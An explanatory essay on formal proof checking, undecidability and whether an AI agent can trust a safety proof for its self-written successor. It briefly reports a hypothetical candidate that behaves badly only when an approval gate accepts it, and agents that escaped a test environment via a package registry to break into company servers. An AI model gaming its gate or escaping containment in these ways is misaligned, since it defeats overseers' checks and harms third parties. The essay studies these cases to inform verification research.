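# Can an AI system accept a safety proof for its successor that it could not have found itself?

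## Formal proofs, proof checkers and the problem of the successor

A formal proof is a text that a machine can check line by line without understanding its subject. Logicians developed the idea in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to give mathematics firmer foundations, and software engineers now use it to show that a program behaves as its designers intended. Formal proofs are relevant to AI safety because of self-improvement. An AI system that can write software can also write its own replacement, and people would like to know that the replacement is safe before it runs. A proof about the replacement's code would be close to the strongest assurance available.

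Suppose an untrusted component, the *proposer*, gives an agent two files. One contains the source code of a *successor*, the agent that is to replace the current one. The other is ten million lines long and purports to prove that this code meets a *specification*, a formal statement that stands in for "safe". The agent could never have found the proof itself, either because the search would have taken longer than its hardware will last or because the argument depends on an idea that its own methods would not have reached. But it has a *checker*, a program that takes a sentence and a proposed proof, always halts, and reports whether the proof is valid. If the checker reports that this proof is valid, should the agent hand over control to the successor?

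Working systems already include a step for making this decision. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which an agent proposes a change to itself, such as a code patch or a rewritten prompt, and an automated gate accepts or rejects it. The gate may be a test suite or a model that scores the result. For the ten-million-line file, the gate is a proof checker.

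### What a checker does

Trinity College Dublin's *Formal systems* defines a formal system as a formal language, a set of axioms and a set of inference rules. The language determines which strings of symbols are sentences. An axiom is a sentence that a proof may contain without justification, and an inference rule permits a new sentence when the proof already contains certain others. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The last sentence is a theorem. T will stand for whichever formal system the agent uses.

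The most familiar inference rule is modus ponens: from A and "if A then B", infer B. Take a toy system with that rule alone and two axioms. The first axiom is N, which we may read as "the successor opens no network connection". The second is N → L, "if the successor opens no network connection, it leaks no data". Here is a proof of L:

1. N (axiom)
2. N → L (axiom)
3. L (modus ponens, from lines 1 and 2)

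The checker compares lines 1 and 2 with its list of axioms and finds a match for each. Line 3 matches no axiom, so the checker compares the two lines that the proof cites and finds that one consists of the other, followed by an arrow and the sentence on line 3. Finally, it checks that line 3 matches the sentence that the proof was supposed to establish, and accepts the proof. The program only compares strings, and none of these steps involves networks or data.

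If we delete line 1 and submit the rest, the checker rejects the text because modus ponens needs N, which is now missing. Yet L is still a theorem, as the full proof shows. A rejection means that the submitted text does not prove the sentence, but some other text might.

Serious systems have more axioms, sometimes infinitely many. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, has a separate induction axiom for every formula of a certain kind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes recognising such an axiom as a routine mechanical task. A formal system must by definition have axioms that a program can recognise, because otherwise the program could not check proofs. A proof has finitely many lines and each line requires finitely many comparisons, so the checker always halts. The work of checking grows with the length of the proof,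 regardless of how hard the proof was to find, so an agent might benefit from a proof it could never have found itself.

### When a valid proof is worth believing

A valid proof is only as trustworthy as the formal system it uses, and logicians distinguish two senses in which a system can be trustworthy.

A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Adding "not L" to the toy system as a third axiom makes it inconsistent, because it then proves both L and "not L". Under the usual rules of logic, an inconsistent system proves every sentence in its language. For any successor, even one designed to do harm, there would therefore be a proof of safety that the system's checker would accept.

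*Soundness* is a stronger property, meaning that everything the system proves is true. Suppose the successor opens a network connection once, at start-up, to fetch an update. Axiom N is then false. The original toy system is still consistent, since nothing in it contradicts N, but it is unsound, and the checker still accepts the proof of L. So the agent in the example needs both a working checker and reason to think that T's axioms are true of the machine and the world in question.

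A security proof can depend heavily on a premise. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) gives an example from cryptography. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption system only if the attacker could factor a certain large number. People called the system "provably secure", but its security rested on the belief that factoring is hard as well as on the proof.

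The terms *decidable* and *enumerable* describe sets, and they mark the difference between checking and searching. A set is *decidable* if some program, given any object, always halts and correctly answers whether the object is in the set. The set of even numbers is decidable because a program can check the last digit. The set of valid proofs in T is also decidable, because the proof checker is such a program. A set is *enumerable* if some program can list its members so that each one appears after a finite time, even if the list never ends.

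Among polynomial equations with integer coefficients, the set of those with integer solutions is enumerable but not decidable. For example, x² + y² = 2 has four integer solutions, and x² + y² = 3 has none. Imagine a program that works through all the equations, trying larger and larger integers in each, and prints an equation whenever it finds a solution. It eventually prints the first equation. It never prints the second, but it also never stops searching for a solution to it. A person can settle this case by noticing that no two of the squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on add up to 3, but no general method can decide whether an equation has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Similarly, a program can list the theorems of any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, but no program can decide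 in general whether a sentence is on the list.

### Sentences and proofs as numbers

To reason in T about a successor that uses proofs, an agent needs T to be able to express statements about proofs. It is not obvious that T can do this, because its subject is whole numbers. In his 1931 work on incompleteness, Kurt Gödel solved this problem by assigning every sentence and every proof its own number.

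The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through one version. First each symbol gets a number: 1 for "0", 2 for the mark ′ that means "plus one", 5 for "=", and so on. The sentence 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Those numbers then serve as exponents on the successive primes 2, 3, 5, and the product is the code:

2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430.

Because every whole number factors into primes in only one way, the coding runs backwards too. The number 18 is 2¹ × 3², which yields the sequence 1, 2, which is the expression 0′, a name for the number one. A proof is a sequence of sentences, so the same trick gives it a code number as well. (Nobody would store proofs this way in practice, as the numbers become absurdly large. The point is that the translation exists and is mechanical.)

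Once sentences are coded as numbers, relations between sentences become relations between numbers. For modus ponens, there is an arithmetical formula M(x, y, z) that holds exactly when x codes some sentence A, y codes A → B, and z codes B. Combining such formulas gives Prf(p, φ), which expresses the proof checker in arithmetic and holds when p codes a proof in T of the sentence with code φ. For any two particular numbers, a finite calculation settles whether Prf holds, and T can prove the result in either case.

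The *provability predicate* is the sentence "there exists some p such that Prf(p, φ)", which logicians abbreviate to □φ and read as "φ is provable". Unlike Prf(p, φ), □φ doesn't refer to a particular proof. T can prove □φ from that proof if φ has one, but may be unable to prove that no proof exists if φ has none.

Using □, we can try to express the soundness of T in T's own language. We do this with a *soundness schema*, a list of sentences of the form □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ"), one for each φ. A single sentence is not enough, because T's language has no adequate way to say "is true". When φ is 0 = 1, the sentence in the schema amounts to the claim that T is consistent.

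Programs can be encoded as numbers as easily as proofs can. Moser and colleagues treat any agent, whether a model checkpoint with its accompanying code or a whole software package, as a finite string of bits and therefore as a whole number. So "the successor with this code satisfies the specification on every input" can be a sentence of T, provided someone has stated the specification formally.

### Why a successor, and why a proof

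The literature mostly treats an agent editing its own code and an agent building a separate machine as facing the same problem. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that an agent that is part of its environment and has versatile enough actuators can in principle alter its own source code. The agent must then predict the behaviour of the result, as it would for any other object in the world. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, build this into their model by having each action specify both what the agent does externally and what internal state it will be in afterwards. The model therefore treats both modifying the code and leaving it unchanged as ordinary actions.

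Under this treatment, even an agent that changes nothing has a successor, namely itself a moment later, and if it wants a justification for relying on that successor, it must find one. Older formal models, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that stands outside its environment, assume that the agent's future versions will keep choosing well, but an agent inside its environment has to establish this. The treatment also allows for drastic redesigns, in which the new system shares no code with the old one or runs across many computers.

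Most self-improving systems today rely on tests to evaluate their successors. The program in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) alternates between running benchmarks and editing its own implementation, and its score on a random subset of SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, rose from 17% to 53%. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes another coding agent that rewrites its own code to get better at programming tasks. These are real gains, and for a coding assistant, a good benchmark may be enough evidence.

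The argument against basing a safety decision on tests is that they sample behaviour only under conditions somebody chose. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, was meant to make an oscillator. It turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would never have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expect systems more capable than people to produce bigger surprises, with worse results.

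Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the score on a bounded test but lowers the true score. This shows that such drift is possible, not that it is common. They also describe a candidate that runs the gate on itself, behaves badly if the gate accepts it and behaves well if the gate rejects it. So no gate that always halts can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. A gate that requires a valid proof rejects every good successor that arrives without one, but if T is sound, it never accepts a successor for which the proven sentence is false.

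Proof has another advantage when the successor is smarter than the agent. If the agent could predict everything the successor would do, the successor would not be smarter. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, concludes that the agent must approve the design without knowing the successor's exact inputs, internal states or actions. The agent can reason about these only through quantified statements, such as "for every input, whatever the successor does, it stays within the limits". Unlike testing, a proof can establish such a statement when the possible inputs are unlimited.

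Fallenstein and Soares call it unrealistic to suppose that an agent would reason about its physical surroundings by formal logic. But they defend formal logic as a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of future versions, where the aim is very high confidence in a definite property. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, from the British research funding agency ARIA, also calls mathematical proof a "critical but underexplored foundation" for verifying AI. However, a proof checker cannot establish whether a specification captures what people mean by "safe".

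### Validity, existence and trust

Discussions of whether an AI system could "verify its successor" often run together three questions that have quite different answers.

- **Validity:** is this text p a proof of φ? In symbols, does Prf(p, φ) hold? The checker settles this every time.
- **Existence:** does φ have any proof at all? In symbols, does □φ hold? No procedure answers this for every φ.
- **Trust:** is everything true that the checker will ever pass? Here the agent needs □φ → φ for every φ that might come up, including sentences that nobody has yet thought of.

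The agent with the ten-million-line file has to decide whether the proof is valid, since the proposer has already settled the question of existence by producing it. Trust becomes a pressing question when the successor will itself accept proofs about actions or further successors. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) states that the first agent must affirm the correctness of any such judgement the second might make, not just one judgement about one action. If both agents reason in T, the natural way to do this is to prove the soundness schema for T within T, but Löb's theorem rules that out for any consistent system of the relevant kind.

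## What a list of provable sentences can and cannot decide

To follow Löb's theorem, we first need to know what a machine can find out about proofs that nobody has seen yet. The theorems of T are enumerable, so a program that lists them will eventually print any provable sentence about a successor's safety. An agent might run this program and approve a successor once it prints the sentence that the successor is safe. Whether this policy works depends on what the agent may conclude while that sentence has not appeared.

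### From a checker to a list and back

Given a checker, we can produce the list by brute force. A program goes through every possible text in order of length, and alphabetically within each length. It runs the checker on each text, with the last line as the sentence to prove, and prints that line if the checker accepts. Every theorem has a finite proof, so the program eventually reaches that proof and prints the theorem. It prints nothing else, because the checker accepts only valid proofs.

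A list can also give us a checker. Suppose we have only a program that prints the theorems of T one after another, without proofs. Our new checker takes a sentence φ and a number n, which serves as the proof. It lets the program print n sentences and accepts if φ is among them. The checker always halts, because T has infinitely many theorems and the program will eventually print n of them. It accepts φ for some n if and only if φ is a theorem.

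Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves the same equivalence for a gatekeeper that decides which programs may run. A set of programs is enumerable exactly when some verifier that always halts can confirm a finite certificate for every program in the set and for no program outside it. He describes such certificates as quick to check, but in one direction of his proof the certificate is a time limit, which the verifier confirms by running the original search for that long.

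Stage numbers have a serious flaw because checking one can take far more computation than checking a proof. Suppose the shortest proof of φ has 1,000 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 100. An ordinary checker reads those characters and makes some comparisons. The brute-force program must first work through all the shorter texts, and there are more than 10¹⁹⁹⁸ of them. The resulting stage number has at most about 2,000 digits and would fit on a page, but anyone who wants to check it has to run the program through all those texts again. The equivalence of listing and checking assumes that a machine can run for any finite time, however long, so an agent with limited hardware can use the proof but not the stage number.

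### Craig's repetition trick

By definition, a formal system must have axioms that a program can recognise. We might expect this requirement to exclude some theories whose axioms a program can only list. In 1953, the logician William Craig showed that it excludes none of them. Suppose a program lists the axioms A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. Craig replaces them with these:

- A₁
- A₂ ∧ A₂
- A₃ ∧ A₃ ∧ A₃

The pattern continues, so the nth new axiom is n copies of the nth old axiom joined by "and". Since "A and A" is logically equivalent to A, the new axioms have the same consequences as the old ones, but a program can now check whether a given sentence is one of them. If the sentence has L characters, the program lists the first L old axioms, builds the new axiom from each, and compares it with the sentence. Any later new axiom would be too long to match, because the nth has at least n characters.

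If we apply the trick to the list of all theorems of T, every theorem S has a two-line proof. The first line is S repeated n times, where n is the stage at which S appears on the list, and the second line is S. The first line is an axiom, but the checker must rerun the list to stage n to confirm this. In a refined version, we repeat each sentence as many times as the listing took steps to print it. Checking is then fast relative to the length of the proof, but the proof is as long as the search was.

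So saying that a sentence has a machine-checkable proof means little until we know which system the proof is in. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) requires a consistent system that is fixed before the statement is chosen. If a proposer could pick the system afterwards, it could add "this successor is safe" as an axiom.

### Why no program can decide provability

The brute-force program never reports that a sentence has no proof. If T is consistent and contains basic arithmetic (Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory of addition and multiplication without induction), no program can decide for every sentence whether T proves it. According to Kang and Kim, Alonzo Church proved a version of this result in 1936, Barkley Rosser weakened its assumption to consistency the same year, and Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson gave the general form in 1953.

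Suppose there were such a program, D. Since D always halts, each of its answers is the result of a finite calculation, and T can express and prove such results. There is therefore a formula Yes(x) such that, for every sentence φ, T proves Yes(φ) if D outputs "yes" on φ, and T proves ¬Yes(φ) if D outputs "no", where ¬ means "not".

We now build a sentence about its own code number. Let d(x) be the code of the sentence we get by filling the blank in formula number x with the number x. This is a mechanical operation on numbers, so T can express it. Let k be the code of the formula ¬Yes(d(x)), where x marks the blank. Filling the blank with k gives the sentence ¬Yes(d(k)), which we call G. By the definition of d, d(k) is the code of G, so T proves the equivalence G ↔ ¬Yes(G).

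What does D output on G?

- If it outputs "yes", T proves Yes(G). D is correct, so T also proves G, and from G it proves ¬Yes(G). T is inconsistent.
- If it outputs "no", T proves ¬Yes(G), and from that it proves G. So G has a proof after all, and D is wrong.

So if T is consistent, D cannot exist. This holds however D works, whether it is a search program or a neural network trained on every proof ever written. Kang and Kim make this explicit for systems in which a statistical model proposes proofs, a checker tests them and some computable rule determines when to give up. Such a system is correct whenever it answers "yes", but it gives up on infinitely many provable sentences. If there were only finitely many of these, we could store them in a table, and the system plus the table would decide provability. A better model finds more proofs with the same amount of computation, but its failure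 to find a proof still doesn't show that none exists.

The same theorem has a consequence for the length of proofs. For each n, there are finitely many sentences of n characters. Some are theorems, and each theorem has a shortest proof, so these shortest proofs have a maximum length, b(n). If a search through all texts of up to b(n) characters finds no proof of an n-character sentence, that sentence has no proof. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) gives an upper bound of this kind using the Busy Beaver function, which measures how long a program of a given size can run before it halts.

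No program can compute b(n), or any function that is always at least as large. If a program could compute such a function f, we could decide whether T proves a sentence of n characters by running the checker on every text of up to f(n) characters and answering "no" if none passed. That would be a decision procedure for provability, which we have just ruled out. A computable function also can't fall below b(n) at only finitely many lengths, since a table could correct those values. Ten to the power 10ⁿ is computable, so for infinitely many n, some theorem of n characters has no proof shorter than that.

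*Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012) suggests that if a formula has a proof, a search will probably find it early, so an agent could decide when to stop searching based on how confident it wants to be that no proof exists. This suggestion draws on work with randomly generated formulas. A sentence about a successor's safety is not a random formula, and a hostile proposer may have chosen the successor because its safety is hard to settle.

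### Waiting for a safety sentence

Let P be a proposed successor, and let S be the sentence "for every input x and every number of steps n, running P on x for n steps produces no forbidden action". Kang and Kim write safety in this form. If its negation, ¬S, is true, then some run contains a forbidden action, and a finite calculation can confirm this.

If S appears at stage 7, the verifier may conclude that T proves S and, provided T is consistent, that S is true. If S were false, some run of P would contain a forbidden action. T could reproduce that run by calculation, so it would prove both S and ¬S and be inconsistent. Concluding that sentences of other forms are true may require the stronger assumption that T is sound.

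Now suppose the program has reached stage one million and S has not appeared. The verifier knows only that S is not among the first million theorems. S could appear at stage 1,000,001, or at a stage that no computer will ever reach. If the program tries texts in order of length, the verifier also knows that S has no proof shorter than the last text tried. Pérez-Acle compares such a list to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it rings. How much harm the uncertainty does depends on what the verifier does in the meantime. Kang and Kim contrast a mathematician, who loses only the time spent searching, with the operator of a computer system, who keeps relying on the system because no test has yet broken it. An agent that keeps its present code until S appears is in the mathematician's position, unless that code is dangerous or the delay does harm.

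In the third case, neither S nor ¬S ever appears, which means S is *independent* of T. The verifier cannot learn this from the list alone, because at every stage the list looks the same as it would if S were about to appear. Yet P is safe in this case. If it were not, some run would contain a forbidden action, T would prove this by calculation, and ¬S would appear on the list. A proof in a stronger system that S is independent of T would therefore also prove that P is safe.

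Independent safety sentences exist. Pérez-Acle's method for building them, applied to T, yields a program q that searches for a proof in T of the sentence "q never performs the forbidden action", and performs the action if it finds one. (A program can refer to its own code by the substitution trick that produced G.) If T proved the sentence, q would find the proof and perform the action. T could verify that run, so it would also prove the sentence's negation and be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, q searches forever and never performs the action, but T cannot prove this. If T is also sound, it does not prove the negation either, because the negation is false.

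For some programs, nobody yet knows whether S is false, provable or independent. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when he wrote in November 2026. He ran the program for up to a million steps and it did nothing forbidden.

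If ¬S appears in the list, the verifier should ask for the input and the number of steps that lead to the forbidden run, and then run P to check. T's consistency is not enough to establish that P is unsafe, because a consistent but unsound system can prove that a forbidden run exists when there is none.

Calude and Jürgensen show in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* that, for sound theories such as Peano arithmetic, the probability that a true sentence of n characters is provable tends to zero as n grows, while the probability that a sentence of n characters is true does not. Independence is common in this sense. But the result counts all sentences of a given length equally, and engineers write their programs with particular properties in mind, so we cannot infer from it how often the safety sentence of a carefully designed system would be independent.

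A *complete* theory proves either φ or ¬φ for every sentence φ in its language. If the theory is also consistent, the list does decide provability, because either φ or ¬φ must eventually appear, and we can then see whether φ is provable. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) uses this fact to derive incompleteness. If T were complete, waiting for φ or ¬φ would decide provability in T, but no program can do that, so T is incomplete.

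Some useful theories are complete, including the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order, for which Tarski gave a decision method. This method can settle claims such as "for every x between 0 and 1, x(1 − x) is at most ¼", and a limit on the output of a simple controller might take this form. But the theory cannot define the whole numbers, so it cannot express the claim that a program stays within its limits after any number of steps.

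### Rice's theorem and the argument from undecidability

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, concerns what a program can decide about other programs rather than about sentences. Arguments that nobody can verify advanced AI usually start from this theorem. It states that if a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no program can decide correctly for every program whether that program has the property.

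The proof depends on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) adapts this idea to harm. Given any program M and an input, it constructs a second program that runs M on the input and then harms people. If M does no harm itself, the second program is harmful if and only if M halts. A procedure that could recognise harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

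Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, so it does not rule out deciding other properties, such as whether a program halts within five steps, which we can check by running it for five steps (Alignment Forum, *Rice's Theorem*). Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to Alfonseca and colleagues that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a trait such as being contained or moral is decidable. This is a fair warning against applying the theorem to every description of a machine. The objection has little force where the specification forbids a definite event, such as opening a network connection, because Kang and Kim show directly from the halting problem, without Rice's theorem, that no program can recognise all the programs that would cause such an event.

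In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that a general AI must be able to run any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to it. He also argues that a formal system strong enough to reason about such an AI must contain arithmetic, so some true safety sentences will have no proof. To extend the argument to finite computers, he uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no program can list the sentences that hold in all finite structures. He concludes that no verifier of general AI can be always right, complete and fast at once. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses similar results to argue that alignment cannot be guaranteed across open-ended conditions.

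Gumbau Mezquita then models a step of self-modification as a function Φ from programs to programs. He asks for which programs Φ preserves safety, meaning that the old and new programs are either both safe or both unsafe. Under certain conditions on Φ, Rice's theorem applies to this question too. From this he infers that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after its next modification, and that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

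Neither inference holds. One condition of the theorem is that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. If T is sound, a Φ that installs a new program only when it comes with a valid proof of safety, and otherwise keeps the old one, never does this, so the theorem does not apply. A safe program then stays safe through any number of steps while its behaviour keeps changing. The agent may not be able to prove this itself, because it would have to prove something about the soundness of T. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting Φ may avoid his theorem, but with some loss of the system's capacity for self-improvement.

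His own example also contradicts the first inference. In that example, the property that plays the role of safety is "gives an answer on every input", and Φ turns any program into one that answers at most the input 0. No program has the property after that step, so anyone who knows that the current program has it can predict with certainty that the next one will not. However, no algorithm can decide whether the current program has the property.

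### What a designer gives up by insisting on proof

The rest of the argument, about fixed programs, has a well-known reply. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers study particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable.

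People on both sides accept the logical point. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) regards powerful AI as impossible to contain but notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". Großmann grants that the theorems he cites describe worst cases and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Gumbau Mezquita himself accepts that exhaustive search can check any fixed finite structure. Kang and Kim say that it misreads undecidability to conclude that no particular program can be proved safe.

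The usual way to write such a proof is to find an *invariant*, a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out forbidden actions. For example, if the network port is closed at the start and no instruction in the program can open it, then it stays closed for every input and every number of steps. Checking each kind of step once is enough, because induction extends the result to runs of any length.

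Advocates of the impossibility argument have a stronger objection, which is that a developer, or an agent choosing its successors, needs a rule that works for every program its research or proposer produces, not just for one chosen in advance. This is close to the situation Rice had in mind. But the rule need not classify every program correctly. Pérez-Acle separates the programs that a gate must admit from those that it may admit. A reliable gate that always halts exists if some decidable set contains all the programs it must admit and no unsafe ones. Undecidability rules out such a gate if the designer insists on admitting every safe program, and it can do so even if the designer leaves infinitely many safe programs optional. But a gate can reliably meet narrower obligations, such as admitting every program that only loads a number and returns it.

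In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose restricting programs at the design stage by building them only from a finite set of components and operations for which we have proofs. The resulting programs form an infinite, enumerable set of systems with the desired property. They also propose that every system should halt within a fixed number of steps. The title of the 2025 version in *Scientific Reports*, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, somewhat overstates the result. A halting limit makes it decidable whether a system is aligned, but as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, it does not make the system aligned, and testing a network whose input has L bits could require trying 2ᴸ inputs.

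A time limit doesn't make the general problem easy, either. Pérez-Acle proves that if programs may run for T₀ steps, any checker that is always right must spend roughly T₀ steps on some of them. One such program does the opposite of whatever the checker concludes about it, like the candidate that Moser and colleagues describe. Any checker that gives a verdict well before the limit gets this program wrong, so a checker that is both fast and reliable must sometimes decline to answer.

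Because of this restriction, the gate refuses infinitely many safe programs, including q. If the designer adds q to the approved list by hand, the enlarged gate still refuses another safe program, its own counterpart to q. Such programs are not especially large. Pérez-Acle built them for four simple certifiers, and each was less than a thousand characters longer than the certifier it defeated. The Linux kernel already uses a gate of this kind, the eBPF verifier, which admits extension programs only if it can prove them safe.

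Pérez-Acle's simulations give a first indication of how many worthwhile programs a designer would lose, though only for toy programs. Among the 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in his test language, methods that never approve an unsafe program certified 98.2% as safe. A much cruder rule, which admits a machine only if it contains no forbidden action, accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states and 47.3% of those with five. He also finds that random programs seldom cause the difficulties his theorems describe, but programs written to defeat the gate always do. These figures suggest that the share of useful AI designs a gate would refuse depends heavily on how good the proof methods are, but they do not show what that share is.

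A refused program may also have a close substitute. If we put the Goldbach program inside a wrapper that blocks the forbidden action whenever the program attempts it, we can prove the wrapped program safe without knowing anything about prime numbers. If the original program was safe, the wrapper never intervenes, so the two behave identically apart from the small amount of computation the check adds. Melo and colleagues suggest a similar filter, which replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default. So when a specification forbids a recognisable event, the designer may have to give up some programs but no safe behaviour.

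This depends on the wrapper detecting the event in time and covering every way it could happen. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access, and broke into servers at the AI company Hugging Face. Kang and Kim point out that a valid safety proof about a formal model of that environment would not have prevented the escape if the formal model had represented the registry only as a way to fetch packages. Harm that emerges slowly from many permitted actions is even harder to block, because no single action would trigger the wrapper.

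Restricting a successor is hardest when it writes and runs its own programs. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program as part of its work, and CSER replies that engineers could build one that does not. For example, they could let it run new code only if the code comes with a proof of safety. But a proof that this successor is safe would have to cover every program the rule might admit, including programs nobody has written yet.

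## Searching for a safety proof and being handed one

A rule that admits new code only with a valid proof doesn't specify who must find the proof. An agent can search for the proof itself, or it can check one supplied by a proposer. Researchers have worked out both designs in detail, and they require vastly different amounts of computation from the agent.

### An agent that finds its own proofs

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof searcher, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with two programs that share its processor. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one, and the other searches for proofs. Usefulness is measured by a *utility function*, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. This function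 takes the place of a specification, so a designer who wants a safe machine has to build safety into the utility function.

To prove anything about a rewrite, the machine needs premises about itself and its surroundings. Schmidhuber gives it six groups of axioms:

- Hardware axioms describe how each processor step changes the memory. One of them states that the instruction pointer, which marks the current place in the program, goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere.
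- Reward axioms fix the cost of each operation and the value of each input. For example, total reward might rise by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- Environment axioms restrict how the world can respond to the machine's outputs. They may be as weak as "the responses follow some computable probability distribution" or as strong as a complete prediction.
- General axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings.
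- Initial-state axioms list what the memory contained at the start, including the machine's own code.
- Utility axioms define the goal.

The machine's code can include a full description of itself, using the same substitution trick that lets any program refer to its own code.

The searcher produces candidate rewrites, called *switchprogs*, each paired with a proof about it. It can lengthen a proof only through a few fixed instructions. One appends an axiom, and another applies an inference rule to two earlier lines. No instruction can add an unjustified line, so every proof is valid at each stage and the machine never has to check a finished one. A more unusual instruction reads part of the machine's memory and appends a line stating what those bits were at a given time. It first makes sure that reading the bits will not change them, as would happen if a program tried to read its own instruction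 pointer.

The searcher is looking for a *target theorem*, the exact sentence whose proof permits a change. In the Gödel machine this sentence has the form

u(switchbit = 1 at time t) > u(switchbit = 0 at time t),

where u is the utility function. Both sides describe the same machine in the same surroundings at the same moment, except for one bit of memory, the *switchbit*. If the bit is 1, the machine hands control to the switchprog. If it is 0, the machine carries on with its present code and keeps searching. The time t has to lie slightly in the future, because recognising the theorem and acting on it take time. Once the machine has proved a target theorem, it confirms that t has not passed, sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t and runs the switchprog. The switchprog can then overwrite everything except the parts of memory that the hardware reserves for itself, such as the clock.

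The proof only has to show which utility is larger, without calculating either. If the machine will run for a long time, a short argument may show that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the faster version. Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. He imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that leaving now is better than going hungry.

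### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* applies to every rewrite the machine makes in this way. It states that running the switchprog now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one later. This follows because the right-hand side of the target theorem describes a machine that keeps searching, so it already includes the benefit of every rewrite the search would later find. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false.

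Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns 10 units of reward an hour. Its searcher finds program A, which earns 12 an hour but does no further searching. If the machine doesn't switch to A, it will find program B ten hours later, which earns 15 an hour. Switching to A yields 1,200 units, while waiting for B yields 100 + 1,350 = 1,450, so the target theorem for A is false. If B were 70 hours away, waiting would yield only 700 + 450 = 1,150, and the target theorem for A would be true. A version of A that keeps the searcher running would be better still. With B ten hours away, it would earn 120 + 1,350 = 1,470.

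So "globally optimal" means better than continuing the search, not better than every other program. There might be a program that earns 50 an hour, but the theorem's comparison excludes it if the searcher would never prove anything useful about it.

Schmidhuber states the theorem for any utility function that can be written formally, assuming the axioms are consistent. But consistency is not enough, because the argument works only if the target theorem is true. If an environment axiom describes the machine's power supply as unlimited when it actually fails under heavy load, the machine could prove that a faster program that uses more power is better, switch to it, and burn out the supply.

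The guarantee is also only as good as the utility function. If that function is badly chosen, the machine would correctly prove that harmful rewrites are useful. The machine may replace the function if the replacement is better by the standard of the present one, and Schmidhuber uses this condition to answer the worry that it would adopt a bogus goal that promised enormous rewards. He also notes that the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, if the best strategy is to press one lever forever.

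### The price of searching

A Gödel machine could look for proofs by brute force, like the program that lists theorems. Suppose that proofs use an alphabet of 64 symbols and that the shortest proof of the target theorem is 1,000 symbols long. There are 64¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of that length, or about 10¹⁸⁰⁶. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10¹⁷⁷⁰ times the age of the universe to test them all. A computer can check the right one in a single pass over its 1,000 symbols, provided that each line cites the earlier lines it depends on. Each additional symbol in the proof multiplies the number of texts to search by 64 but adds only one symbol to check.

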